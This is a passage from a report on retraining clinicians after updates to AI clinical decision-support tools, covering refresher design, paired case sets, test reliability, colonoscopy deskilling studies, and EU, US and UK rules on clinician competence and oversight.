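If the answer to any of these questions is yes, staff need a refresher. The list leaves out overall accuracy because an update can raise it and still make the tool work poorly for one group, like the patients without blood tests in the simulation by Siddappa and colleagues. Following the aviation rule, the hospital should treat "we don't know" as a yes. For example, if its test data include only 12 pregnant women, it can't tell whether the new version is worse for them, and it should tell staff that.

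The size of the refresher then depends on what people have to do differently.

| Refresher | When it fits | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| None, only an entry in the version history | The output is the same for every test case | Nothing |
| Notice | One sentence can explain the change and the right response to it | Read a message or watch a short video |
| Case set | An alert or its absence means something different, or one group has new errors | Work through about 12 cases in 15 minutes |
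| Simulation | Staff have a new task or must work in a different order | Practice with the new version on invented patients |
| Supervised practice | The tool has a new use in which mistakes would be dangerous | Have a trained colleague check their first few real cases |

According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, Mayo Clinic makes one-minute videos in which clinicians tell their peers about a small update or new feature. Vanderbilt University Medical Center lets clinicians try tools in a simulated record system. Colin Walsh, a Vanderbilt informatics researcher, cautions that clinicians in a simulation have set aside an hour and aren't being paged, unlike in their normal work. Vanderbilt therefore also places experienced users beside their colleagues when a tool goes live. The hospitals' own staff described these methods, and the article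 gives no results for any of them.

People in different jobs may need different refreshers after the same update. If a new threshold doubles the number of sepsis alerts, the nurses who answer them may need to practice deciding whom to see first, but a surgeon who sees one alert a month may need only a notice.

#### What goes into a case set

The most useful cases show the old and new output for the same patient, followed by what happened. If most of an update's new errors are in patients over 80, one case could be an 84-year-old with a mild fever and new confusion who turned out to have sepsis. Version 3 raised an alert for this patient and version 4 does not. To test the clinician's judgment, the exercise first shows the patient's data and version 4's output, and reveals version 3's output and the outcome only after the clinician has decided what to do.

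A set of 12 cases might contain four new errors, two corrected ones, four cases that both versions get right and two that both get wrong. It should include missed patients as well as false alarms, because the Berlin students became careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. It should also state the real error rates, because a third of these cases are new errors and a clinician might otherwise conclude that the tool has become useless. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw errors, even though the tool was performing as well as expected.

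To build such pairs, a hospital needs both versions of the tool and patients with known outcomes. Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health, told TechTarget that the health system runs new tools in the background for months before anyone sees their output. A hospital that ran an updated version this way while still using the old one would collect pairs from its own patients. This is impossible if the vendor replaces the old version overnight, which is another reason to ask for notice of updates in the contract.

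#### Timing and people who miss it

The best time for a case set is probably the last few days before the change. Staff who train a month early keep using the old version with the new one in mind, and may forget the lesson by the time they need it. If training comes a month late, they have already treated patients with the wrong expectations of the tool.

Some clinicians will miss the refresher whatever date is set. The hospital can record which version each person last trained on and offer the refresher when they next log in. As with update cards, anyone who has been away should see the current version compared with the one they knew. A doctor who moves to a hospital with an older version also needs a refresher, so aviation's practice of treating each direction of change separately is useful here too.

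Whether to block access until someone finishes the refresher depends on the tool. A radiologist can read scans without the image-reading software for a morning. But hiding sepsis alerts from an agency nurse at the start of a night shift could be more dangerous than letting her see them before she has been trained, so a two-line explanation beside the first alert would be safer.

#### Checking that it worked

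A hospital should check clinicians' decisions on new cases, because people can learn to assess their own performance more accurately without making better decisions. Liu reanalyzed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, some of them after a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the average error in their self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. It had no measurable effect on how often participants gave the right answer when the AI was wrong (an estimated drop of 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0).

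Like the training cases, the new cases need to include many in which the AI's advice is right. In another dataset that Liu reanalyzed, people who did better when the AI gave wrong advice about works of art tended to do worse when its advice was right.

Short tests are too unreliable for deciding whether an individual passes or fails. Suppose a test includes five cases with wrong advice, and clinicians must catch at least four to pass. A clinician who generally catches 80% of these errors would fail 26% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass 19% of the time. The combined results of 40 nurses would show much more reliably whether the refresher worked.

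Later checks should also measure more than how much clinicians use the tool. Mayo Clinic reviews a tool after 90 days, looking at how often individual clinicians return to it, what they say about it and what they ask the help desk. This would show whether they have adopted the new version, but not whether they follow it when it is wrong. A rise in repeated use could even mean that they have stopped checking its advice.

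### Retraining staff for the two-version alert

Under this scheme, the two-version hospital alert described earlier needs a case set. A notice could explain that about half of its alerts are now right, up from less than a third. It is harder to explain how the meaning of no alert has changed, because the overall figures don't show the patients who matter most separately.

Suppose that version 2 flags only patients whom version 1 would also have flagged. Of the 2,000 patients, 153 then lose their alert, and 20 of these (13%) are ill, compared with 2.1% of all patients without an alert. A nurse who hears only the 2.1% figure would reasonably relax about this higher-risk group. She would also be slow to learn about the risk from experience. Only 1% of all patients are both ill and in this group, so she would have to care for 299 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and she would still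 have to find out that version 1 would have flagged that patient.

The hospital can find these patients by running both versions on its records. If many of them share a feature, such as a normal temperature, the hospital can use the case set to teach staff to look for it. The table gives a possible plan and the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Send a notice with the date, the version number and the new meaning of an alert and of its absence | Untested with clinicians. The photo users studied by Mohanty and colleagues formed conflicting theories when they knew only that a model was new |
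| Give nurses and doctors 12 paired cases, including four ill patients who lose their alert | Proposal. Seeing an aid miss faults helped engineering students tested on the same day |
| Have a trained colleague on each ward for the first shifts | Vanderbilt's practice when tools go live, with no published results |
| Test staff on new cases after a week and again after three months | Proposal. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts |

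A hospital with 20 wards could test the plan while carrying it out. It could randomly assign ten wards to receive only the notice and ten to receive the case set as well, then compare how staff in the two groups respond to ill patients who trigger no alert. If the case set helped, the other ten wards could receive it a few weeks later.

### Refreshers at set intervals

Some skills fade even if the tool stays the same. The best evidence on how fast comes from resuscitation, where a manikin can measure every chest compression. In a systematic review of advanced life support training, Yang and colleagues (2012) found that health workers' knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year, skills faster than knowledge. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to practice every month,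 every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of those who practiced monthly gave excellent compressions, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% in the other groups. But only 26 people in the monthly group completed the trial, compared with 46 to 48 in each other group, which suggests that many could not keep up with the schedule.

The resuscitation results may not apply to decision support, because most clinicians rarely perform resuscitation, while a radiologist may use an image reader 50 times a day. The radiologist gets constant practice using the tool but little practice catching its serious mistakes. No comparable trial seems to have measured how quickly the habit of checking a tool fades, so any interval for a refresher, including the usual one year, is a guess.

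Regular use of a tool might also weaken the skills that clinicians need when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI tool that marks polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

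AI may not explain the whole drop. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and Sánchez notes that trends over time, the season or a different mix of patients could explain the change. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though these are too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

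In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the results differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practice that part less and direct their attention elsewhere, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend scheduled work with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials.

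A later trial found no loss of skill, measured by how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
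| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than before. The less experienced group seemed to have improved after the AI phase, but this gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the confidence interval allows a drop of about five points. The two studies are therefore compatible with a small loss of skill, or with none. The Norwegian trial has a better design because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed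 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Practicing without the tool is a reasonable precaution even on this evidence, especially before an update that might make the tool miss more. A department can use the same sessions to measure how well its staff perform without it. It should assess them as a group, because one doctor's detection rate of 28% over 100 colonoscopies has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is larger than the drop in Poland.

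A yearly refresher can't replace training after an update. If a tool changes in February and the next course is in November, staff work for nine months with outdated expectations. The course also needs new examples each time the tool changes.

### How many updates staff can absorb

Retraining people takes time that hospitals may not have. Edwina Bhaskaran, chief clinical systems and informatics officer at Mayo Clinic, told TechTarget that everyone is fighting for attention and time. If a doctor uses eight tools, each tool changes four times a year and each change needs a 15-minute case set, the doctor spends eight hours a year on refreshers. For 500 such doctors, that is 4,000 hours. Bansal and colleagues thought that repeatedly retraining experts might be impractical because of the time it takes. They thought it a deeper problem that an update can alter a model in so many small ways that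 nobody can summarize them for a person.

Frequent updates also give staff little time to use what they have learned. If a clinician needs six months to recognize a new pattern of errors, a tool that changes every three months will change again before they recognize it.

Bundling several changes into one release would help with both problems. Two releases a year instead of four would halve the doctor's eight hours. Staff would compare the version they know with the new one, without having to learn the versions in between. Some changes would cancel out, as when one update reverses a patient's recommendation and the next restores it.

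But bundling updates makes patients wait longer for improvements. The update in the earlier example corrects 130 errors per 1,000 patients and introduces 80. At a hospital where 1,000 patients a month get a recommendation, delaying that update by three months means 150 more wrong recommendations than releasing it immediately, assuming that staff respond to both versions equally well. If staff are slow to spot the 80 new errors, releasing the update early without training could lose some or all of that advantage. A bundle also changes more at once, and if something goes wrong, it is harder to tell which part caused the problem.

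A sensible compromise is to release an update immediately if it fixes a dangerous fault, with a notice the same day and a case set soon after, and to hold other updates for the next planned date. This could work even for a model that learns continuously. The maker could keep training a copy while the hospital used a fixed version at the bedside, and replace that version only on dates when the hospital had trained its staff. Mayo Clinic already sends its newsletter about clinical systems on the same day every month. If hospitals fixed update dates in the same way, managers could put the training on the rota months ahead.

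## What competence the rules require

No law or professional standard in the EU, the US or the UK seems to require hospitals to retrain clinicians whenever a tool changes. Most rules give the maker or the hospital a broad duty, and professional regulators hold the clinician responsible for the decision. An update can trigger other duties, such as new labeling, and some of these could lead to training.

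### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. A hospital is usually a deployer, but it can also be a provider if it builds its own model.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system with an understanding of its limits and risks. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, when the amending law entered into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

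A hospital that offers its staff no training or guidance would still break the rule, but it probably would not if its nurses attended a sensible course and learned little from it. The measures must suit people's experience and training, the setting and the patients, and also cover people who use the tool on the hospital's behalf, such as agency nurses. The duty applies to AI systems of every risk level, including a chatbot the hospital provides. It may not apply to a simple drug-interaction warning, because the Act's definition of AI excludes basic rules that people write by hand.

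Lawmakers made the change on the grounds that a strict duty does not suit every organization and burdens small ones most. This argument makes sense for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it is weaker for a hospital, which has the same duty under Article 4.

Article 4 does not mention updates, but the lawmakers' explanation refers to lifelong learning, so a hospital could hardly argue that one course on a retired version meets the duty forever. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. Either the examples or the objectives could clarify whether clinicians need new training when the version changes.

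### EU rules for high-risk tools

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk AI systems. Three of its articles directly concern what clinicians know, and the Omnibus did not change their wording.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maker | Instructions for use that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks, how to interpret its output and any changes planned in advance |
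| 14 | Maker | A design that lets the people overseeing the tool understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and override it |
| 26 | Hospital | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The instructions must also describe maintenance, including software updates, and, where appropriate, the tool's performance in particular patient groups. This covers much of what a clinician needs to know. But the instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 does not require the maker to list the patients for whom the recommendation has reversed.

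Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. In Skitka's flight simulation, awareness alone did not stop people from missing events that the aid failed to flag.

Article 26 comes closest to a true competence requirement, but it covers only the people the hospital assigns to oversee the tool, and the Act does not say who they should be. A hospital might assign every doctor who uses an image reader, or only the head of radiology. If it assigned only the head, a night-shift radiologist would have only the general protection of Article 4. Article 26 also sets no syllabus, test or refresher interval. Overseers must have the competence the tool requires, so a major update could make their earlier training inadequate, but the hospital would have to work that out for itself.

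#### When the rules reach medical devices

Decision support software that counts as a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. For these tools, the duties in the table begin on 2 August 2028. They begin earlier, on 2 December 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. A triage tool may also be a medical device, and the article that sets the dates does not specify which date then applies. A hospital with such a tool would be safer preparing for the earlier date.

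By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's, and it can then limit the matching duties in the Act. The articles it may limit include 13 and 14 but not 26, so the hospital's duty to use trained overseers should remain.

If a maker first sold a tool before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not define a significant change. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, but changing a threshold probably would not, even though the new threshold might alter the advice for more patients. The rule gives makers a reason to postpone a redesign that would improve the tool.

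### What US rules expect of clinicians

US law excludes some decision support software from device regulation on the assumption that clinicians can check its advice for themselves. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to qualify, the software must be intended to let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Because the test concerns the maker's intent, nobody has to show that doctors do review the basis, or that they could find a mistake if they did.

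The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to make review possible, the software or its labeling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor would need all of this to judge a recommendation, but it can protect against wrong advice only if the doctor reads it, understands it and has time to use it.

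The FDA doubts whether a professional can independently review advice intended for time-critical decisions, but it has not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency also considers how automated the software is, the National Law Review reports. A sepsis alert that pages a nurse would therefore be more likely to be regulated than a tool that helps an oncologist plan treatment over several days.

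The 2026 guidance is more permissive in another respect. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This could make errors introduced by an update harder to spot, because doctors would not see a list in which they might notice that last month's first choice is now third.

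A tool might also lose the exclusion after an update, for example if its maker replaced readable rules with a model whose reasoning doctors cannot follow. The maker would then have to deal with the FDA, but the doctors who use the tool would have no new duty to train.

#### Hospital accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025. They recommend ongoing education in the proper use of AI tools. Digital Health Insights reports that they want staff to have both general AI literacy and training for the particular use. This division is better than the one in Article 4, because a general course cannot teach a nurse what a specific sepsis alert misses. But the guidance is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance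 on Responsible Use of AI*.

A certification followed in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). It is also voluntary, and it certifies hospitals, not products. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* lists "transparency, education and training" and performance monitoring as two of its five areas. A hospital that linked these two areas, so that a change found in monitoring led to new training, would have something like a refresher triggered by an update. Certification alone does not show that a hospital has made this link.

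#### States and medical boards

State medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their recent disputes over AI have mostly been about who may practice medicine, not what training doctors need to use AI tools.

In Utah, a company called Doctronic runs a pilot in which AI handles refills of certain prescriptions. A doctor currently reviews each decision before it goes to the pharmacy, but in a later phase doctors would review decisions afterwards. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that a majority of the state's medical board asked in April 2026 for the pilot's immediate suspension. Board members complained that nobody had consulted them and worried about who would be liable for mistakes. The state refused, arguing that the doctor's review kept the program safe. That argument depends on how competent the reviewing doctors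 are at catching errors, which neither side's letter seems to have settled.

Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint in May 2026 that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes as the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The firm concludes more generally that states will let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but will expect licensed people to remain accountable.

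From January 1, 2027, a new California law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgment when AI decision support informs care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) adds that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law. It is unclear what steps are reasonable, but a lawyer could plausibly argue that they include telling doctors about a major update, since it is hard for doctors to exercise judgment about a tool if they don't know it has changed.

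Professional bodies have gone further than the boards, but their policies have no legal force. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, adopted a policy in 2026 calling for regular audits of AI clinical review tools. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that a significant change to a model, its training data or a clinical guideline could trigger an audit. The policy explicitly addresses updates, but the audits check the tool and not the people who use it. The AMA also supports standardized AI training in medical school and more courses for practicing physicians. In November 2026, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards issued a joint report on oversight, liability and preparing the workforce, according to NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026).

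### What the UK expects

The General Medical Council (GMC) registers UK doctors and sets their professional standards. The GMC advises in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. They must work within the limits of their competence and keep up with developments that affect their work. Those developments presumably include new versions of a tool, but doctors can keep up with these only if someone announces them.

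The GMC deals with responsibility for these tools better than most regulators. It recognizes that many doctors have no part in buying or updating the tools they use, and expects those who create, test or update a tool, including any doctors involved, to remain responsible for that work. If a consultant on a hospital committee lowers the threshold of a sepsis alert, the consultant is responsible for that decision, and the doctor on the ward is responsible for how they act on the alert.

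Pharmacists are in a similar position. In April 2026, their regulator reminded them that they remain "personally accountable" when they use AI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement*.

In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires hospitals that deploy health software to manage its clinical risks under a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. This requirement also covers modifications to software already in use. Training is one way to control a risk, so when software is updated, someone should ask whether staff need training, although the hospital decides.

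Regulators have received few complaints about clinicians' use of AI. HSJ (2026) reports that the GMC received eight in 2025, two of which went to investigation, and six more in the first half of 2026. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four in 2025 and one in 2026. These counts are a poor measure of how often clinicians misuse AI, because a patient who receives poor advice may never learn that a tool was involved.

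### What the competence frameworks cover

Professional and educational bodies have tried to define what these general duties mean in practice. The most prominent new framework comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. After a review of existing work, a working group drafted competencies and gathered feedback from focus groups and, over several rounds, from experts. The AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* set a target of fall 2026 for the final report, and the association has now published the competencies.

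| Framework | Who it is for | How it deals with change |
|---|---|---|
| AAMC | Medical students, doctors in training and practicing physicians | Aims to align competencies with AI's evolving capabilities |
| AI-PACE | Doctors at every stage of their careers | Replaces short, one-time courses with learning that continues |
| MedBiquitous | Medical learners and the institutions that teach them | Includes learning about AI's possible future |

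The AAMC wants doctors to share a foundation in AI concepts, understand the ethical and legal issues, and be able to use and evaluate AI with colleagues. Kim, Johl and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PACE*, focus more on timing and found that existing teaching is often brief and that later training does not reinforce it. The most forward-looking framework is from MedBiquitous, which develops standards for health education. Under it, learners explore where AI may be going, including artificial general intelligence, while recognizing how uncertain such forecasts are.

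All three frameworks mainly address how medicine changes over a doctor's career, which is sensible because a national framework cannot mention every product. But a doctor could have thought carefully about long-term developments in AI, such as superintelligence, and still not know that the hospital had just replaced its sepsis model.

A list in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* is more useful at the bedside. It includes identifying a system's intended use, recognizing patients unlike those in its training data, understanding its performance figures, detecting implausible outputs, recording when one relies on or overrides the tool, and reporting incidents. An update can change what clinicians need to know for the first four. The list omits knowing which version is running, which would be easy to add.

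Other reviews suggest that the field has no common standard yet. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026) calls the recommendations for medical students fragmented. *AI in the Health Sector* presents its competencies as a first proposal that may have to change with the technology and the results of new courses. Employers that wanted to require "AI competence" today would first have to choose a definition.

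### How to check competence

A hospital can check competence in several ways, and the easiest methods reveal the least.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance record | Who received training, when and on which version | Whether they learned anything |
| Quiz | Whether they know the facts, such as what an alert means | Whether they use those facts when making a decision |
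| Simulated cases with planted errors | Whether they reject wrong advice and accept right advice | How they behave when tired, busy or interrupted |
| Audit of real decisions | What they do with patients | Errors that never come to light, and what they would have done without the tool |

An attendance record is probably enough to satisfy much of Article 4, since the law requires measures rather than results. A quiz also checks knowledge. However, the physicians in Qazi's trials had all completed substantial AI training, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

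Simulated cases test the skill itself, provided that the scoring counts both kinds of mistake. For yes-or-no advice, a simple measure of how well someone tells good advice from bad is:

discrimination = share of right advice accepted + share of wrong advice rejected − 1

A discrimination score of 1 is perfect, and someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice before a course, then accepts 70% and rejects 80% afterwards. A test that counted only planted errors would show a large improvement, from 60% to 80%. But the discrimination score is 0.5 both times, because the doctor now rejects more right advice as well as more wrong advice and is no better at telling them apart.

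In practice this doctor could do worse after the course. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the doctor originally makes 13 mistakes, by rejecting 9 right recommendations and accepting 4 wrong ones. After the course the doctor makes 29, by rejecting 27 right recommendations and accepting 2 wrong ones.

A test that decides whether an individual may use a tool also needs many cases. If the test includes 20 pieces of wrong advice and a clinician must catch at least 14 to pass, someone who catches 80% of errors would fail about 9% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 6% of the time. Those error rates are tolerable, but if a third of the cases contain wrong advice, the test needs 60 cases, which would take 75 minutes at the pace suggested earlier for refreshers. A doctor with eight tools that each change four times a year would spend 40 hours a year being tested.

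An audit uses real cases but collects evidence slowly. If a tool is wrong for 2% of patients and a quarter of these errors are discovered, as in the earlier example, 1,000 cases would give the hospital only five known errors to judge a doctor by. Audits are therefore better for finding problems across a department than for certifying one doctor.

### Whether certification should be mandatory

The first argument for a mandatory certificate is that clinicians' training in AI is uneven. The AAMC found that 77% of US and Canadian medical schools included AI in their curricula in 2024, up from 53% the year before. The content ranges from optional lectures to required courses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Clinical reasoning isn’t going away’*. Most practicing doctors graduated before such teaching existed. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in clinical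 practice* found that clinicians want to learn more but lack structured ways to do so.

Leaving clinicians to decide whether they need training is risky. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that doctors in interviews the regulator commissioned felt confident about managing AI's risks. But in several of the experiments described earlier, clinicians misled by wrong advice were no less confident. A required test could reveal weaknesses that clinicians had not noticed in themselves. It would also give patients some assurance that the doctor responsible for a decision has practiced making such decisions with AI.

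The most obvious objection to certification is its cost, which grows quickly, as the test above shows. Certificates can also go out of date within months. Certifying everyone on every version would keep certificates accurate but would hardly be affordable. A five-year certificate would be cheap, but it would be little evidence of competence with the current tool. No trial has shown that certified clinicians catch more errors than others.

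Miriam Hoffman, who leads academic affairs at Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine, told Becker's that nobody knows which cognitive skills doctors will need in 15 years. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, an article in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 took the more radical view that AI alone will provide better care in cognitive tasks than doctors working with AI. The chief executive of an AI health company and a technology investor helped write the article, and both have a financial interest in the question. If the article is right about a given task, certifying doctors to overrule the tool could make care worse. The hospital would still need people who could tell whether a new version was as good as the last, but not every doctor would need that skill.

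The hardest objection is that, after an error, a maker or hospital could point to the certificate and argue that the doctor should have known better. MDDUS's *AI in the NHS must support doctors* argues that AI should not transfer new risks to the doctors expected to use it. MDDUS defends doctors in legal disputes, so it has an interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable.

The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents is useful here because it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Suppose that a retrained tool stops flagging some patients over 80, nobody tells the ward, and a doctor sends one of these patients home. The maker controlled the retraining and could have compared the two versions. The hospital could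 have tested the update or warned its staff. The doctor had authority over the discharge but did not know about the new weakness, so most of the responsibility should lie with the maker and the hospital.

If the doctor had practiced on cases with exactly this kind of error a week earlier, the doctor would bear more of the responsibility for it. Training can therefore shift responsibility fairly when it gives people knowledge they can act on. A general certificate in AI literacy does not shift it fairly, because it would make the doctor look prepared for an error the course never mentioned.

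Splitting the requirement between professional bodies and employers would avoid some of these problems. Professional bodies could test skills that remain useful after most updates, such as interpreting a positive predictive value or recognizing a patient outside a tool's intended group. Employers could train staff on particular tools, record the version covered, and decide after each update whether the training is still valid. They would have to give staff paid time for this training, and the maker would have to supply a comparison between versions, because the hospital could not otherwise describe the differences on which it was certifying people.
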